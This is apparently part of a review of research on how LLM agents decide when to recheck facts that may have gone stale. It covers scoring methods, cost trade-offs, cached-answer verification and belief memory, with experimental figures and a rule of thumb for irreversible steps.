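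### Choosing which fact to check

Song and Cai developed a method called EnvProbe and tested it in their three small worlds. It gives each fact a score, which is the sum of four numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\rho = c + d + s + u.$$

- $c$ is the fact's importance to the task, relative to the most important fact.
- $d$ is how closely the next action depends on it.
- $s$ is the estimated number of steps since the last check, divided by 10 and capped at 1.
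- $u$ is 1 minus the agent's stated confidence.

Suppose the migration agent is about to start billing. The database name might score 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 3.1, and mail's port 0.3 + 0 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.4. If the highest score reaches a set threshold and the agent has checks left, the agent looks up the true value of the highest-scoring fact and plans again. Each check takes a step that the agent could have used for the task.

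The main measure was terminal world-state accuracy, the share of tracked facts that the agent has right at the end of a run. In the world of interdependent tools, accuracy was 0.431 with EnvProbe and 0.313 with checks at regular intervals. In the two spatial worlds, the figures were 0.341 and 0.303. Song and Cai also removed parts of the score in the tool world:

| Score used to choose checks | Final accuracy |
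|---|---|
| All four parts | 0.431 |
| Without importance | 0.271 |
| Without dependency | 0.310 |
| Without time since last check | 0.405 |
| Without stated uncertainty | 0.488 |
| Importance and dependency only | 0.491 |

Importance and dependency mattered most in deciding when to check again. Using the agent's stated uncertainty lowered accuracy, which is plausible because agents are often poorly calibrated. An agent that checks only the facts it says it is unsure of will also miss errors in the facts it is confident about.

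However, removing stated uncertainty cut task success from 20.5 to 8.2 percent. Song and Cai explain this as a trade-off between correcting beliefs and having enough steps left to finish the task. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a task needs ten successful actions within 20 steps, and checks make each remaining action more likely to succeed:

| Checks | Steps left for actions | Chance that each action succeeds | Chance of finishing the task |
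|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50% | 59% |
| 4 | 16 | 75% | 92% |
| 8 | 12 | 90% | 89% |
| 10 | 10 | 95% | 60% |

The agent's picture keeps improving down the table, but after a few checks it starts to run out of steps.

This may not fully explain the experiment. Removing a part of the score can only lower it, so with the same threshold the agent should tend to check less. It may instead have checked the wrong facts for the task or checked at worse moments. The trade-off also did not appear in the spatial worlds, where using only importance and dependency gave better accuracy and task success than the policies Song and Cai compared it with.

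Two other results make the benefit of checking less certain. In the spatial worlds, an agent that never checked scored 0.387 in one comparison, higher than the 0.341 EnvProbe scored in another. These scores may not be directly comparable, since a policy based on stated uncertainty scored 0.352 in one comparison and 0.303 in another. In the tool world, where EnvProbe had its largest gain, the scoring program recorded no checks that corrected a wrong belief. Song and Cai attribute this to a limitation of the program, but how the checks raised accuracy remains unclear.

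The agent was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that still had more than half of the facts wrong at the end. The experiment therefore can't show how often a current model should check, or whether its stated confidence would be useful. For current models too, though, accuracy and task success can move in opposite directions whenever steps are limited, so a tester comparing rules for checking should report both, along with the number of checks.

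### How doubt grows with time

EnvProbe treats every fact as equally stale after ten steps, even though some facts change much faster than others. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, use each fact's rate of change instead. In their model, a fact flips away from its recorded value at a rate of $\lambda$ per step and flips back at a rate of $\mu$. If $q$ is the probability that the recorded value is now wrong, then after $\Delta$ more steps without new evidence it becomes

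$$q(t+\Delta) = q_\infty + \left(q(t) - q_\infty\right)e^{-(\lambda+\mu)\Delta}, \qquad q_\infty = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}.$$

For one group of facts in the experiment, the rates are $\lambda = 0.004$ and $\mu = 0.006$. Here $q$ is 0 right after a check confirms the recorded value, then rises to 4 percent after 10 steps, 16 percent after 50 and 25 percent after 100. It never goes above 40 percent, because a value that has changed may have changed back. If changes were permanent, $q$ would keep rising towards 100 percent.

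Suppose that a check takes 5 steps and that acting on an outdated value wastes 20. The check is worthwhile once $q$ exceeds 5/20, or 25 percent, which happens 98 steps after the last check. If acting on an outdated value would waste 100 steps, the agent should check again after only 13. If it would waste just 10, the agent should not check at all, because $q$ would have to exceed 50 percent and never does.

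At some point an agent may have so much doubt about a fact that it should stop using it. A check is then useful only because the old value might still be right. If using an outdated value costs $\ell$, and needlessly avoiding a correct one costs $g$, the value of a check is

$$\min\{q\ell,\ (1-q)g\}.$$

This is zero when the agent is certain either way. With $\ell = 20$ and $g = 10$, it peaks at 6.7 steps when $q$ is one third.

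ERRAND also accounts for how often the agent uses the fact and how long the answer will stay useful. It then compares the value per step of checking with a threshold that rises when the limit on checking is tight. The agent can update facts it comes across during its normal work without taking extra steps.

Wu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, which ran deliveries and other errands for 2,000 steps in a simulated world. It started with 26 correct facts, such as which paths were open, and wasn't told when any of them changed. Without rechecking, it succeeded on 85.8 percent of the steps that relied on a fact that was still true, but on only 6.3 percent of those that relied on a fact that had changed. The table shows success rates on all steps where a recheck could have mattered, with at most 12 checking steps per 100.

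| What the agent rechecks | Steps spent on checks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 51.1% |
| Random facts | 10.6% | 60.8% |
| Facts on a fixed schedule | 10.8% | 61.4% |
| The most doubtful fact, whatever the check costs | 12.1% | 61.9% |
| Facts chosen by ERRAND | 10.9% | 71.9% |

Without a budget limit, the policy that always rechecked the most doubtful fact spent 70.7 percent of its steps on checks and reached only 67.4 percent success. ERRAND limited its checks to 11.0 percent of steps on its own and reached 71.4 percent success. Another policy was told which facts were outdated and hid them from the agent, but it reached only 53.8 percent because the agent still didn't know the current values.

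Fixed schedules work badly when facts change faster than the developer expected. In a second simulated world, a schedule based on published estimates of how long facts last scored 68.3 percent at the slowest rate of change and 46.7 percent at ten times that rate. ERRAND scored 69.7 and 67.5 percent at the same two rates.

ERRAND's gain was less clear on the steps where the agent used a fact from its briefing. Its lead there over rechecking the most doubtful fact was 1.8 points (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.5). With a smaller model, its lead on the main measure fell from 10.0 points to 2.1. The method also depends on good estimates of doubt, and success fell by 13 points when the researchers made these less accurate. A developer could use old backups or change logs to estimate how often real facts change.

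### Trusting, verifying or solving again

An agent with a stored answer can reuse it, verify the facts behind it or solve the task again. *When Nothing Announces the Change* compares these options when databases change silently. Its method, Derivation-Certificate Memory, stores each answer with the look-ups that led to it. For a payment, these include finding the contact with a given phone number and that contact's payment address. Before the agent reuses the answer, a program repeats the look-ups without calling the language model. If any result differs, the agent solves the task again.

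Let $v$ be the probability that the stored answer is still right, and let $R$, $V$ and $S$ be the costs of reusing, verifying and solving. If a wrong answer costs $L$, the expected costs are:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Trust | $R + (1-v)L$ |
| Verify | $V + vR + (1-v)S$ |
| Solve again | $S$ |

Suppose reusing an answer carries a penalty of 1, verifying it 2 and solving the task 10. If the answer has an 80 percent chance of still being right, verifying it and then either reusing it or solving the task again has an expected penalty of 4.8. Trusting the answer without verifying it is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 19. If the chance falls to 10 percent, the expected penalty with verification rises to 11.1, so the agent should solve the task again without verifying first. These calculations assume that verification catches every outdated answer and that a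 new solution is always right.

The benchmark's main results cover 700 tasks. The cost figures combine tool calls, model calls and tokens.

| Option | Accuracy, nothing changed | Accuracy after a change | Cost per success, nothing changed | Cost per success after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 83.4% | 18.4% | 82.8 | 379.1 |
| Verify | 80.7% | 70.6% | 86.8 | 162.9 |
| Solve again | 72.4% | 68.9% | 206.7 | 219.3 |

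Verifying had little downside when nothing had changed and worked best when something had. But on tasks that required an action, such as a payment, judging by completion rates alone would have led to the wrong choice. After a change, agents that trusted their memory completed 43.3 percent of these tasks, compared with 40.6 percent for agents that verified it and 37.1 percent for those that solved the task again. However, the agents that trusted their memory also accounted for nearly all of the actions taken on the wrong target.

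A simpler approach is to let stored answers expire after a fixed time. In a test where changes came at unpredictable moments, the best timer gave 70.1 percent accuracy after a change, compared with 89.1 percent for a version of the verifying method that also told the agent what had changed. When only irrelevant records had changed, the shortest timer made more than seven times as many model calls as that version.

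In a separate simulation, when an answer depended on many facts, checking them all took as much work as solving the task again. Checking fewer facts takes less work but can miss changes. To confirm which song a user had played most, the method rechecked only the songs that had been near the top. When the experimenters moved a lower-ranked song into first place, this partial check missed the change in all 18 tests. A full scan caught all 18 changes but took an average of 27.6 look-ups, compared with 8.8 for the partial check.

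The researchers had also written the checks by hand for nearly all of the 700 tasks. On 87 unfamiliar tasks, the model wrote its own checks. With these, accuracy after a change was 55.9 percent, about the same as the 55.2 percent from solving the task again, but each success cost 23 percent less.

### What explicit belief-keeping adds

An agent that keeps better track of what it has seen should need fewer checks. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the transcript of a Qwen3-8B agent with a compact memory made of lists of numbers. One part of the memory is meant to hold what the agent has observed. Eight others represent different possibilities for what it has not seen, such as where a laptop might be. After each action, LAMB updates these possibilities according to how well each one predicted the result.

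After training, the agent completed 92.5 percent of tasks in ALFWorld, a household simulation, within 30 actions, and 83.5 percent of tasks in ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments. The same base model, trained to use its full transcript, completed 62.5 percent of the ALFWorld tasks and 40.5 percent of the ScienceWorld tasks. With PABU, an earlier method that stores the agent's beliefs as text, the figures were 86.5 and 61.5 percent.

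Only part of the improvement came from the beliefs. When Ding and colleagues retrained the agent without LAMB's memory as input, it still completed 80.0 percent of the ALFWorld tasks. A strong model may also do well without such a memory. Gemini 3 Flash, with its full transcript and no training on these tasks, completed 97.5 percent of the tasks in ALFWorld, but only 72.5 percent in ScienceWorld.

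LAMB reduced wasted effort in ALFWorld, where 16.4 percent of its actions were redundant, compared with 34.1 percent of PABU's. Retries of actions that had already failed made up 20 percent of PABU's actions and none of LAMB's. In most of its redundant actions, LAMB looked again at something it had already seen. The information was probably still in its memory, because eight steps after an observation, a linear probe could pick it out from four options 98.4 percent of the time.

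Objects in ALFWorld stay where they are unless the agent moves them, so checking again is usually wasted effort. Where things can change without the agent noticing, some repeat checks would be sensible, but these results do not show whether LAMB would make the right ones.

Another approach is to prompt the agent to investigate. The prompts in *Seeing Isn't Believing* have an agent compare each result with what it predicted. In *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, Fang and Ke (2025) instead told agents to test their assumptions before planning. When a simulated robot arm always missed its target position by the same amount, Gemini Flash 2.0 succeeded 80 percent of the time with these prompts and 6 percent with the best alternative. For GPT-4o, the figures were 22 and 12 percent.

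When the arm was accurate, the best alternative did as well as the new prompts. On a task of rearranging several stacks of blocks without knowing at first what was in the inventory, GPT-4o succeeded 26 percent of the time with the new prompts, compared with 50 percent for the best alternative. Both models are old, but the results suggest that telling an agent to investigate helps mainly when its assumptions are wrong.

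### A rule of thumb

An agent should check a fact when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the harm an error would do, is greater than the burden of checking. It should always check before a step it cannot undo. The figures below are invented, except for the chance given for the database, which assumes a 1 percent risk of change at each of the 48 steps since the agent last read the setting.

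| Next step in the migration | Fact | Chance of being wrong | Cost of an error | Cost of a check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect to billing | Its port | 5% | 1 minute | 30 seconds | Go ahead |
| Start billing on north | Its database | 38% | 30 minutes | 1 minute | Check |
| Let the clean-up job run | What is in the folder | 1% | Permanent loss of the backup | 1 minute | Always check |

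An agent often notices a mistake it can undo, as when a connection to the wrong port fails. If it permanently deletes something because of a wrong belief, finding out afterward is too late. The estimated chance of error may also be much too low, particularly if it is based on the agent's own confidence. If the agent can't check before an irreversible step, it should ask the user or not take the step.

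The agent should check immediately before the step, because the fact may change between the check and the step. Where possible, the command itself should include the condition, for example by deleting the folder only if it contains no backup. The rule also applies to actions the agent scheduled earlier, such as the clean-up job.

Writing the rule into the agent's instructions may not be enough. The agents in CivBench checked for threats much less often than their guide recommended. In the clinic-booking test by Kadu and colleagues, showing the agent the current location worked far better than reminding it to check. For important facts, the harness should therefore look up the current value and show it to the agent just before the action. It can also block irreversible commands until someone checks again.
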